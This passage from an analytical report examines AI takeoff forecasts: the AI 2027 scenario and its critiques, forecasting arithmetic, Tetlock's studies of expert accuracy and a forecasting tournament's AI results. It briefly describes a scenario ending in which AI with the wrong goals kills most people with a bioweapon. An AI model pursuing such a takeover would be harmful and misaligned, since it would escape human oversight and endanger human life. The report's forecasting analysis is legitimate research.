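Takeoff in the story lasts about a year, so roughly 70% of Lifland's probability is on slower takeoffs. He gave a 20% chance that takeoff would last at least twice as long as the whole story, which runs from 2025 to 2030. He also said slow takeoffs feel less pressing because people would have time to deal with them later. That is a sensible reason to write about a fast takeoff, but it makes the choice of story a poor guide to what its author expects.

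Subtracting one median date from another also overstates the typical wait between the automated coder and top-expert AI, which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland's median dates for the two milestones, 2032 and 2035, are three years apart, but his median estimate of the gap was about 1.25 years.

An invented example reproduces these figures. Suppose the automated coder is equally likely to arrive in 2028, 2032 or 2046, and top-expert AI is equally likely to follow 0.5, 1.25 or 7 years later. If the coder's arrival date and the delay are independent, top-expert AI has nine equally likely arrival dates.

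| Automated coder | After 0.5 years | After 1.25 years | After 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2028.5 | 2029.25 | 2035 |
| 2032 | 2032.5 | 2033.25 | 2039 |
| 2046 | 2046.5 | 2047.25 | 2053 |

The median of the nine dates is 2035. It is pushed later because a slow second stage can add almost six years to the typical gap, while a fast one can save only nine months. The effect depends on how the stages are related. If an early start always went with a short gap and a late start with a long one, the only possible dates would be 2028.5, 2033.25 and 2053, and the median would be 2033.25, exactly the sum of the two stages' medians. Lifland expects early starts to go with fast takeoffs, though the link is looser than in this example.

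Published distributions can also be conditional. The forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 40% chance on that assumption and a 10% chance if regulation or a deliberate pause slows development. If the assumption has a 75% chance of holding, the overall probability is 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 10%, or 32.5%.

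### The arithmetic of detail

A scenario forecast can be improbable even if each step looks likely, because every event it requires lowers its probability. If ten independent events each have an 80% chance, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. At 90% each, it is about 35%.

However, the steps in a takeoff story are rarely independent. Suppose there is a 70% chance that AI research is easy to automate and a 30% chance that it is hard. Each of the ten steps has a 95% chance of happening if it is easy and a 45% chance if it is hard. Each step still has an overall chance of 80%, but the chance of all ten is now about 42%. Lifland gives a reason to expect such a link. If AI automates coding soon, that is a sign that automating it took less computing power and fewer new methods than many people expected, and the later milestones probably need less of both too.

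Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the opposite error the "multiple-stage fallacy". Someone can make almost any outcome look unlikely by dividing it into many stages, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying. The result is too low if the probabilities ignore what the success of earlier stages would reveal, or if the outcome could happen without some of the stages. A forecaster should therefore estimate how likely each stage is *given that all the earlier ones have happened*, and include other routes to the same outcome. In one ending of *AI 2027*, for example, AI kills most people with a bioweapon. Lifland said the team thought human extinction was "overdetermined" once everyone depended on AI with the wrong goals, and that the bioweapon was only one way it might happen.

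Yudkowsky's point about other routes supports a fast takeoff less strongly than it supports superintelligence at any speed. Many paths could lead to superintelligence eventually, so doubts about one of them matter little, but far fewer could get there within a year of the automated coder. Robots and chip factories take too long to build, so if the software feedback loop were weak and the initial speed-up small, most of the alternatives would fail too.

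The most useful probability is usually that of a whole class of outcomes, such as "superintelligence arrives less than a year after the automated coder, by any route". Sorting the events in *AI 2027* shows how much of the story could change and still fit that class.

| Event in the story | Does a takeoff of under a year require it? |
|---|---|
| AI fully automates coding | Yes, but not in 2027 |
| AI speeds up research enough to reach superintelligence within a year | Yes |
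| Nobody imposes a long pause | Yes |
| China steals the leading company's AI | No, though it increases the pressure to race |
| An employee leaks a memo about warning signs | No |
| AI develops the particular goals in the story | No |
| AI releases a bioweapon in 2030 | No, since this happens after the takeoff |

Lifland gives a 30% probability to a takeoff of under a year. Suppose that, if it happens, the theft has a 30% chance, the leak then has a 20% chance, and a committee vote like the one in the story then has a 20% chance. The probability of the fast takeoff with all three events is about 0.4%, while its probability with or without these events remains 30%. Showing that the theft is unlikely would lower the 0.4% but hardly affect the 30%.

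The class still needs a threshold and a time limit that a later observer could check. "AI changes the world dramatically" would include so many outcomes that a high probability for it would reveal almost nothing about takeoff.

### titotal's critique of the timelines model

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the forecast of when takeoff would begin. Much of that forecast relied on METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete at a given success rate. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the horizon would keep doubling at a steady rate, setting aside any speed-up from automated research. He also gave a 45% chance that each doubling would come faster than the last, and a 10% chance that growth would slow down.

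titotal's main objection concerned the accelerating curve. The first doubling took 4.5 months, and each later one took 10% less time than the one before. The times 4.5, 4.05, 3.65 and so on add up to 45 months, so the horizon became infinite after 45 months whether it started at 15 minutes or at a nanosecond. The original model also included no uncertainty about the 10%, although the forecast depended heavily on it.

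Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that the speed of doubling should depend on what AI can already do. Anyone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore lengthen the first doubling time, which would delay the whole curve. Their reply addresses the nanosecond example but doesn't explain why the figure is 10%. Lifland told AXRP that for the original model he had just picked a value that seemed roughly reasonable.

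They also disagreed about whether the horizon should ever become infinite. titotal argued that a person could accomplish a lot in a thousand years, so even a thousand-year horizon would require an extraordinarily powerful AI. Lifland replied that the horizon compares AI with people, so an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If developers can build such an AI with a finite amount of computing power and better methods, growth in the horizon must accelerate at some point. This is a reasonable argument that growth will eventually accelerate, but much weaker evidence that it would do so by 2027.

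titotal also showed that two different curves, each with three adjustable numbers, fit METR's data about equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other reached only a few months. A model can therefore match the past closely and still say little about the future. When the AXRP host, Daniel Filan, asked whether someone with different intuitions could just as legitimately put the infinite horizon in 2045, Lifland said the problem was currently unavoidable.

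Other criticisms exposed plain mistakes. When the model was run backwards, it implied that AI tools had slowed research in earlier years. Lifland traced this to a coding error and found that fixing it moved the median date for a superhuman coder nine months later. The authors also agreed that a graph they had circulated did not come from the model. They paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. After corrections prompted by both critics, and a few that the team made on its own, the median from Lifland's time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The method's probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

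The authors and titotal never agreed on how people should use such a model. titotal thought it was too weak to guide major life decisions and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. The authors answered that people already have to act on some guess about AI, and that a rough model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. Publishing the model made its errors easier to find, and the authors corrected them. But the size of those corrections is a good reason to treat the original output as a record of assumptions that still needed checking.

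The critique covered only the start of takeoff. The forecast of takeoff speed used the separate calculation based on human working times, so a faulty horizon curve does not directly undermine it. The speed forecast needs to be examined separately, and its inputs were at least as uncertain.

### What the AI Futures Model changed

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the separate forecasts with one model covering both the start and the speed of takeoff. Full coding automation comes about three to five years later in the new model than in the old one, largely because AI speeds up research less before that point.

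Lifland told AXRP that the old timelines model had wrongly assumed that if AI made researchers twice as productive, software would improve twice as fast. This ignored that improvements become harder to find. Near the limits of software, even a millionfold boost to productivity might produce little progress. The old takeoff calculation avoided this mistake because it compared people and AI working on the same remaining problems.

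The milestone also changed. The old model forecast a superhuman coder, as useful to a company as 30 copies of each of its programmers, all working 30 times as fast. The new model forecast an automated coder, which only has to replace the existing programmers. The new model gave a later date even though its milestone is easier, so the outlook changed by more than the difference between the dates.

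The new model treats coding separately from research taste. By Lifland's recollection, even unlimited coding labour would speed up software progress by only about 15 times with a fixed supply of chips, because researchers would still need computing power to run experiments. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, so Lifland expects it to drive most of any very fast takeoff.

For takeoff driven by taste, the outcome depends mainly on how much a given improvement in software increases research effort through better taste, and how much more accumulated research the next improvement of the same size requires. If the first is larger, progress accelerates, much as it does when r is above 1. Suppose each tenfold improvement in software increases research effort twentyfold. Progress then speeds up if the next tenfold improvement requires ten times as much accumulated research, and slows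 down if it requires thirty times as much.

The project estimates the required research from the history of AI since the 2010s. It estimates the effect on taste from surveys about how much the best researchers at AI companies outperform typical ones, and from how quickly AI has passed through the range of human ability in other fields. Lifland said that almost nobody had publicly studied how fast taste improves as AI becomes more capable. The new model is better organised than the old one and allows for growth in computing power, but its most important number for a fast takeoff is still largely a judgement.

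Judgement also affects the start date. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, while Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both now thought that METR's time horizon was doubling faster than they had assumed. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the horizon an automated coder needs from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. New measurements explain part of the change, but the cut from three years to one came from a new opinion about what the measurements mean.

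The August 2026 update relied less on this judgement because it added a forecast based on coding uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up programming. Its authors were much less uncertain about what uplift corresponds to an automated coder than about what time horizon does. Each author then chose weights for three methods of forecasting the milestone. Using several methods gives some protection if one is wrong, but the weights are another judgement to examine.

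### A set of contrasting scenarios

*The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), presents five scenarios that differ along two axes. The first is whether automated research produces rapid progress towards AI that can do almost any task by itself, or progress levels off. The second is whether one actor dominates advanced AI or several compete. Progress is gradual in *Plateau* and *Big AI* and faster in *Diplomacy*, *Arms Race* and *Takeoff*. Each scenario has two endings.

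In *Plateau*, developers run short of good training data, investment falls, and one company gambles on a training run with five times as much computing power as any earlier public model. In one ending, the run brings modest gains, and society has time to adapt to useful but limited AI. In the other, it produces reliable AI agents, a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, and criminals use it for a wave of automated hacking. Which ending occurs depends on how the training run turns out, rather than on a decision people make, as in *AI 2027*. Including *Plateau* in the set therefore makes readers consider that the technology itself might disappoint.

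A government can use a set of scenarios like this to check whether a proposed policy would work in each one, and readers can challenge the assumptions that CFG lists. Someone who has read only a story about a fast takeoff may never have considered what to do if progress stalls.

CFG considered assigning likelihoods to its scenarios but decided not to, because it wanted readers to explore each possibility and the decisions leading to it. Without likelihoods, however, readers cannot use the set to determine which plan deserves the most resources. A policy that works in four scenarios and fails in the fifth could be excellent or terrible, depending on how likely the fifth is. Readers also cannot use later events to check the set's calibration, because it contains no probabilities to score.

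Readers may also assign probabilities to the scenarios without noticing. Three of the five involve fast progress, so weighting all five equally would give those three a combined 60%. But CFG chose how many scenarios to include based on what it thought policymakers should see. For example, it left out combinations with powerful, freely downloadable models and no large-scale misuse, even though it did not consider them unlikely. A reader who doubts the software feedback loop might assign 30% to the three fast scenarios combined, 60% to the two gradual ones combined, and 10% to the chance that none of the five fits.

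Even then, the result would not be a probability of fast takeoff as the running example defines it. The Centre for Future Generations requires only a threefold speed-up for automated research, and at that pace ten years of ordinary progress would take more than three years. It considered an extremely abrupt takeoff, from half-automated research to superintelligence in under a month, as one of 25 initial factors but left it out of the final nine. Its scenarios cover more kinds of outcome than *AI 2027* but do not systematically vary the speed of takeoff.

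The two projects are not fully independent either. CFG's group of 20 experts included Kokotajlo and Lifland, as well as Tom Davidson, and CFG used *AI 2027*'s estimates of computing power as an upper limit in most years. Agreement between the two projects should therefore count for less than agreement between teams that worked separately.

### A checklist for scenario forecasts

1. What conclusion do you want to test? State it as a class of outcomes with a threshold and a time limit, such as superintelligence within a year of the automated coder.
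2. Which events does the conclusion need? Estimate each one given that the earlier ones have happened, and add the probability of other routes. Ignore events that only fill out the story.
3. Where did the important numbers come from? Find out whether the authors made each estimate before or after they wrote the story, and how much of it was judgement. Then see whether another reasonable assumption would fit the same data and give a very different answer.
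4. Where does the story sit in its authors' distribution? Look for their most likely date, median, slow tail and any conditions. For speed, use their estimate of the time between milestones instead of subtracting one median date from another.
5. If there are several scenarios, do they vary the factor you care about? Look for missing cases and shared sources, then give each scenario a probability and include the chance that none of them fits.

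## Checking the record of expert forecasters

Examining a forecast can uncover weak estimates, but it cannot show how often people who reason the same way are right. The best-known study of that question, Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), found that hedgehogs, who rely on one big idea, predicted politics less accurately than foxes, who draw on many. The finding is well supported for political experts, but using it to discount a takeoff forecast that relies on one big cause requires several further steps, some of which are weak.

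### How Tetlock tested the experts

Between 1987 and 2003, Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts in politics, universities, business and journalism. They typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience. He asked each of them about countries inside and outside their specialism. According to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the expert usually rated three possible outcomes from 0 to 10. The ratings had to add up to 10, so a rating of 7 meant a probability of 70%. The three outcomes might be, for example, economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%.

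The questions covered periods of 1 to 25 years. According to Open Philanthropy, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due when the book came out. The published results therefore mostly cover periods of one to five years.

Sources differ on the number of forecasts. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner give about 28,000 in the lead essay of Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), while WNYC Studios, in a radio interview with Tetlock, gives more than 82,000. Both figures describe the same data, probably because the smaller one counts questions answered and the larger one counts the probabilities in those answers. If every question had three possible outcomes, 28,000 answers would contain 84,000 probabilities, but some questions had only two, which lowers the total.

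Tetlock scored calibration and discrimination separately. A calibration score of 0.01 meant that an expert's probabilities missed the actual frequencies by about 10 percentage points on average, and a score of 0.04 meant about 20 points. He compared the experts with several mechanical methods. The simplest, which he nicknamed the dart-throwing chimp, was random guessing that gave every outcome the same probability. Others used base rates or extended recent trends. The most elaborate were statistical models that predicted a quantity from its own past values and those of related quantities.

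### Foxes, hedgehogs and formulas

Thinking style made a significant difference to accuracy, but education, years of experience, access to classified information and left-right politics did not. Tetlock used a questionnaire to place each expert on a scale from hedgehog to fox. Hedgehogs extended one idea to new subjects, had little patience with people who disagreed, and were confident in their own forecasts. Foxes combined ideas from many sources, distrusted grand theories and doubted how well anyone could predict politics. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a review on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, reports the results on an accuracy score where higher is better.

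| Forecaster or method | Score |
|---|---|
| Statistical models | 0.07 |
| Cautious extension of each case's trend | 0.035 |
| Aggressive extension of each case's trend | 0.025 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| All experts | 0.00 |
| Base rate for the whole period, including later events | 0.00 |
| Random guessing | −0.01 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Base rate from the recent past, narrow version | −0.025 |
| Base rate from the recent past, broad version | −0.045 |

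Foxes did better than random guessing and hedgehogs did worse. The statistical models did far better than any of the forecasters, explaining 47% of the variation in outcomes on average, compared with about 20% for the best foxes and less than 7% for the worst hedgehogs.

Foxes also predicted better inside their own field than outside it, while hedgehogs predicted worse inside theirs. An expert who knows more can find more facts that fit their theory, and Tetlock told WNYC Studios that experts with very strong opinions use their knowledge selectively, to justify increasingly extreme predictions.

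According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*, hedgehogs' most damaging error was predicting too much change. They were also more likely than foxes to call an outcome certain or impossible, and slower to learn from mistakes. When a forecast failed, hedgehogs changed their views by 19% of the amount their own earlier probabilities implied, compared with 59% for foxes.

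Tetlock tested whether his scoring had treated hedgehogs unfairly. He gave extra credit for bold forecasts that came true, adjusted for question difficulty, and gave partial credit for near misses. Foxes stayed ahead under every adjustment except implausibly generous credit for near misses, which closed the gap.

Hedgehogs did much better as a group than individually. Collins reports that the average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of all the foxes'. The hedgehog average beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the fox average beat about 70% of individual foxes. Hedgehogs believed in different big ideas, so their extreme errors partly cancelled out. Averaging would help much less if they all shared one theory, because they would mostly repeat each other's errors.

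### What the study did not show

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) states that the book's original study showed that experts struggled to outperform specialists from other fields, and had trouble beating base rates on questions such as whether a leader would lose office. The paper rejects the common summary of the book as proof that experts predict no better than a dart-throwing chimpanzee. Tetlock also told 80,000 Hours, in *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, that using the book to dismiss expert opinion on Brexit was a "somewhat dangerous misreading".

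The exaggeration has a basis in fact, since the experts did only slightly better overall than random guessing. But random guessing was harder to beat than it sounds. Collins relays the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that Tetlock chose hard questions and offered only sensible answers, so a random guess could never be that an economy would grow by a million per cent. Easier questions would have given experts more chances to show what they knew. The experts also clearly outperformed a group of Berkeley undergraduates, which most summaries leave out.

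### Hedgehogs and rare events

Tetlock added in the WNYC interview that hedgehogs would be over-represented among the experts who made the most spectacularly far-sighted predictions of the previous 50 years, even though foxes had better "batting averages". His example was Winston Churchill, who warned about Nazi Germany from 1933, when most British politicians disagreed. Churchill saw threats to the British Empire everywhere, and the same outlook led him to oppose self-government for India and to compare Gandhi to Hitler.

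The Long Now Foundation's *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (2007), a summary of a talk by Tetlock, lists more forecasts by hedgehogs. They foresaw the civil war in Yugoslavia, Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and the collapse of the internet bubble. They also predicted a global depression, a nuclear attack by a developing country and a Dow Jones index of 36,000, none of which had happened by the time of the talk.

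A made-up case shows how both findings can be true. Suppose forecasters consider 100 possible upheavals, of which five will happen. A hedgehog gives each one a 90% chance, and a fox gives each one 5%. The fox is far more accurate, with a Brier score of about 0.05 compared with the hedgehog's 0.77. But the hedgehog can claim to have predicted all five upheavals, which the fox called unlikely, so anyone who looks for forecasters by starting from famous successes will find the hedgehog.

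This matters for takeoff because an average score gives every question the same weight, so missing a world-changing event lowers a forecaster's score no more than missing a change of finance minister. A hedgehog's low average shows that warnings about huge events are usually false, but some may still deserve attention if the event would be serious enough. Churchill's correct warning about Germany is equally poor evidence for any new warning, because it leaves out the false alarms.

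### Forecasts over 25 years

In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked forecasters how likely certain countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, with a test explosion as proof, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders, including secession. The last of the 25-year questions reached their deadline in 2022. Tetlock and colleagues chose nuclear status and borders to give forecasters "a sporting chance", since both change slowly and for partly understood reasons.

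| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a 25-year horizon | 42 | 40 |
| Share in which the change happened within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
| Specialists' average Brier score, all periods | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters' average Brier score, all periods | 0.057 | 0.092 |

On nuclear weapons, the specialists beat both the other forecasters and a base rate that Tetlock and colleagues calculated with hindsight. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of declaring itself a nuclear power, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others, so their advantage did not come simply from predicting new nuclear powers more often. On borders, both groups beat the base rate, but specialists did no better than the others. Errors also grew with the length of the forecast about two and a half times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons.

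These results are evidence against the view that nobody can predict anything political beyond five years, but they are fragile. Only 13 people took part in 1988, including four nuclear specialists, and 34 in 1997, including 11 nuclear specialists and nine border specialists. Tetlock classified them by how they described their own work. Participants spent about a minute on each country and had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points, rounding very small chances down to zero. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero.

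The number of events was small too. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers in the period. They count as five cases in the table because forecasters answered questions about Pakistan and North Korea in both years. The specialists' advantage therefore depends heavily on their forecasts for three countries. Tetlock and colleagues warn against drawing sweeping conclusions and see their work mainly as a reason to run better studies.

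The 1997 group also forecast nuclear war. On average, specialists gave it a 5% chance within ten years and 11% within 25, while the others gave it 13% and 18%. No war happened, so the specialists scored better. A single war before 2007 would have reversed the ranking, giving the specialists an average Brier score of 0.85 on the two questions, against 0.73 for the others (lower is better). Tetlock and colleagues point out that this must happen whenever the best forecasters are more dismissive of a catastrophe than everyone else and it occurs.

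They recommend the logarithmic score for such questions. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, and lower is better. Suppose a catastrophe happens after one forecaster gave it 10% and another gave it 1%. Their Brier scores are fairly close, at 0.81 and 0.98. Their logarithmic scores are 2.3 and 4.6, so the forecaster who was nearly certain of safety scores twice as badly. The choice of score affects who looks like a good forecaster of fast takeoff, because disagreements about fast takeoff are often about how small a probability should be.

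### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock's original study showed that some experts predicted better than others, but the evidence on whether people could improve came mostly from his next large project. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran a tournament in which five teams and a control group forecast hundreds of geopolitical events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one team, the Good Judgment Project, and recruited thousands of volunteers online. A typical question was whether a clash in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013.

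The project selected the most accurate 2% of its volunteers each year, called them superforecasters and put them in teams. It also assigned some volunteers at random to an hour of training in probability, base rates and common biases. For its official forecasts, it combined the volunteers' answers and moved the result further from 50%, because each volunteer knows only part of the evidence and a plain average therefore tends to be too cautious.

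*Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) collects the main results. Kokotajlo wrote the review several years before *AI 2027*.

- The project's error was 60% lower than the control group's in the first year and 78% lower in the second.
- About 70% of superforecasters kept that rank the following year, which would be almost impossible if they had only been lucky.
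- Forecasters in teams were 23% more accurate than those working alone.
- The training improved accuracy in all four years.
- Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary volunteers looking 100 days ahead.

The scores behind these figures add the errors on "yes" and "no", so they are double the Brier scores used elsewhere in this report. The best superforecaster of the second year scored 0.14, which would be 0.07 on the report's usual scale.

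The project also did 25% to 30% better than a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* attributes this to the project's best method of combining forecasts, a more cautious explanation than the one writers often give, which credits individual superforecasters. The result is therefore weak evidence that one talented generalist would beat one specialist.

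When volunteers reported which parts of the training they had used, only the use of comparison classes (similar past cases) was significantly linked to accuracy. That supports starting from the outside view. But IARPA chose questions for which reasonable probability estimates lay between 10% and 90%, and Open Philanthropy notes that most closed within one to six months. A method that works for next spring's elections may not work for an unfamiliar technology over ten years. Superforecasters' accuracy did hold up well to about a year ahead, while ordinary volunteers did little better than chance that far ahead.

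### Why long-range accuracy is hard to study

Open Philanthropy makes grants based on forecasts of ten years or more, so it looked for better evidence on their accuracy. It concluded that we can learn very little from the historical record. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, for example, forecasters predicted that automation would advance by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear whether any machine built by then, such as a chess computer, fits that description. Precise forecasts, such as one from 1972 that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, are easy to check but less common.

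Precise forecasts have other problems. Few forecasters gave probabilities, so readers cannot tell how confident a mistaken forecaster was. Few studies compared the forecasts with those of a simple method, so a high success rate may only mean that the questions were easy. Many forecasters had little reason to be careful because nobody planned to check their answers. Open Philanthropy commissioned a new study of old forecasts and found it hard to learn from as well.

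Takeoff forecasts can avoid some of these faults. "Less than one year from automated coder to superintelligence" is much more precise than "high-IQ machines", and Lifland attaches a probability to it. But even precise forecasts won't give forecasters a track record until the milestones arrive.

### From political experts to AI takeoff

Tetlock sorted people by how they think, not forecasts by how many causes they rely on, which weakens the case against single-mechanism forecasts as the work of hedgehogs. A fox who has considered chip factories, robots, regulation and the wider economy may still conclude that software research will determine the speed of takeoff. Davidson and Houlden's simulation relies on the software feedback loop, but they put wide ranges on its main parameters and warned readers not to trust the specific numbers. Unlike Tetlock's typical hedgehog, Kokotajlo has moved his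 dates both later and earlier as his view of the evidence changed. A scenario with dozens of events could also come from a hedgehog with one fixed idea.

Tetlock's results count against a general rule that forecasts with a narrow structure are inaccurate. The most accurate forecasts in his study came from statistical models, each of which applied one formula. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita defends a similar approach in Cato Unbound. He gathers facts from many experts, as a fox would, and runs them through a single game-theory model, as a hedgehog would. He says that the CIA and others credit such methods with about 90% accuracy. The economist Robin Hanson objected that a fair test would need open competition against a wide range of foxes. The statistical models had long records to learn from, while the equation for the software loop has no data from fully automated research.

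Takeoff forecasts also differ from Tetlock's questions in that they are often conditional, such as a forecast of how fast progress will become if AI fully automates research. The economist John Cochrane argued in the same Cato Unbound debate that hedgehogs are better at such questions because a few firm principles help to separate cause and effect from distracting detail. He cited Milton Friedman, who argued in 1968 that continued inflation would not keep unemployment down. Tetlock and Gardner doubted that hedgehogs have this advantage but agreed that someone should test it. Testing is difficult because only forecasts whose conditions come true can be scored, and a forecaster who fails can claim that the conditions were never quite met. Neither Cochrane's few examples nor Tetlock's study settles whether hedgehogs are better at conditional forecasts.

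Base rates are also easier to establish for politics than for takeoff, because governments fall, borders move and economies slow down often enough for a forecaster to count the cases. Hedgehogs lost accuracy largely by predicting more change than the record supported. Whether a forecast of fast takeoff makes the same mistake depends on which past cases it is compared with, and that choice is disputed. Base rates can also mislead. In Tetlock's study, the two base rates drawn from the recent past did worse than random guessing. A forecaster should still start from past cases, but should try several comparison classes and be less confident when the resulting base rates differ widely.

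The lack of any precedent weakens the case for trusting specialists too. Nuclear specialists had watched several countries build weapons. AI researchers can measure computing power and how much AI speeds up their work today, but nobody has watched AI research continue without people. Their knowledge might help as much as the nuclear specialists' did, or as little as the border specialists' did. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the next section covers, directly compared specialists and superforecasters on AI.

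The studies still justify giving less weight to forecasters who are nearly certain and can't say what would change their minds, whatever kind of forecast they make. Suppose two people rely on the software feedback loop. One gives a fast takeoff a 95% chance and can name no result that would change her mind. The other gives it 35% and lists the measurements that would raise or lower his estimate. Tetlock's findings are a good reason to treat the 95% as too high, but almost no reason to change the 35%. They count just as much against a sceptic who relies on one argument, such as the shortage of chips for experiments, and calls a fast takeoff impossible.

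They also support using several forecasts that disagree, including bold ones, rather than choosing one. They do not show how much to discount a forecast for hedgehog behaviour. Even the best foxes' forecasts explained only about a fifth of the variation in outcomes. Those forecasts were on questions with far more precedent than takeoff, and mostly looked no more than five years ahead. Replacing a hedgehog's forecast with a fox's would probably remove some overconfidence but leave a great deal of uncertainty.

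## Checking the record of forecasts about AI

In 2022, superforecasters and specialists answered the same questions about AI. When some of the answers could be checked in 2025, both groups had expected much slower progress than happened. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than happened, with the actual pace roughly 65% to 90% of the pace in its scenario. All these results concern progress before takeoff, and nobody can yet score a forecast of how fast takeoff itself will go.

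### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasting and debate between June and October 2022. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate, but the participants did not persuade each other. Forecasting closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

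By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares those answers with the forecasts. Four questions were about AI benchmarks, and both groups of forecasters gave low probabilities to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
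|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better, but it is hard to say by how much. If the four results were independent, multiplying the probabilities would favour the experts by a factor of about 65. But a general surge in language models would raise all four scores together. If one surge explains all four results, they count as roughly one, and the experts' advantage is only a factor of two to four.

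Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. AI specialists may have known more about their subject. Or specialists may simply expect a lot from their own technology, and AI happened to progress quickly.

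Over all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile.

Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. On the AI benchmarks, a forecast of no change would have been badly wrong. The same rule would also score very well on takeoff every year until takeoff began, so its good average score is no reason to rely on it here.

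The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There is weak evidence that the medians were more accurate than predicting no change, but they were not more accurate than extending the past trend.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The institute hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose views about long-run risk to trust. It divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and those estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

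A short-run forecasting record can support a view about 2100 only if skill over three years carries over to much longer periods and skilled forecasters lean towards one view. Nobody can test the first condition yet, and the tournament's results don't support the second. If the most accurate quarter of forecasters disagree about AI risk in much the same way as the least accurate quarter, selecting the best forecasters doesn't reduce the disagreement.

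Worried and sceptical forecasters scored about equally on the short-run questions, so these scores cannot settle the long-run question. They do not show that people who worry about AI are right because they expected faster progress on benchmarks, or that the worry is exaggerated because the best forecasters doubt it.

The near-zero correlations come from 38 questions over less than three years, few of them about AI, so they don't prove that forecasting skill is useless over long periods. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does say so, the superforecasters' penalty on the logarithmic score would be 4.6 and the experts' would be 2.4.

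### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

The tournament's participants made their forecasts before ChatGPT was released, so more recent forecasts are a fairer test of today's experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presents the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. So far, the panel's forecasts have also underestimated how quickly AI would improve on benchmarks.

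In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reported these forecasts, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 33%. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. The four best models at the time of the survey had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, including two that none of those models had solved. The forecast was still wrong, because the question asked for the best single score. But each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so the size of the error means less than it seems to.

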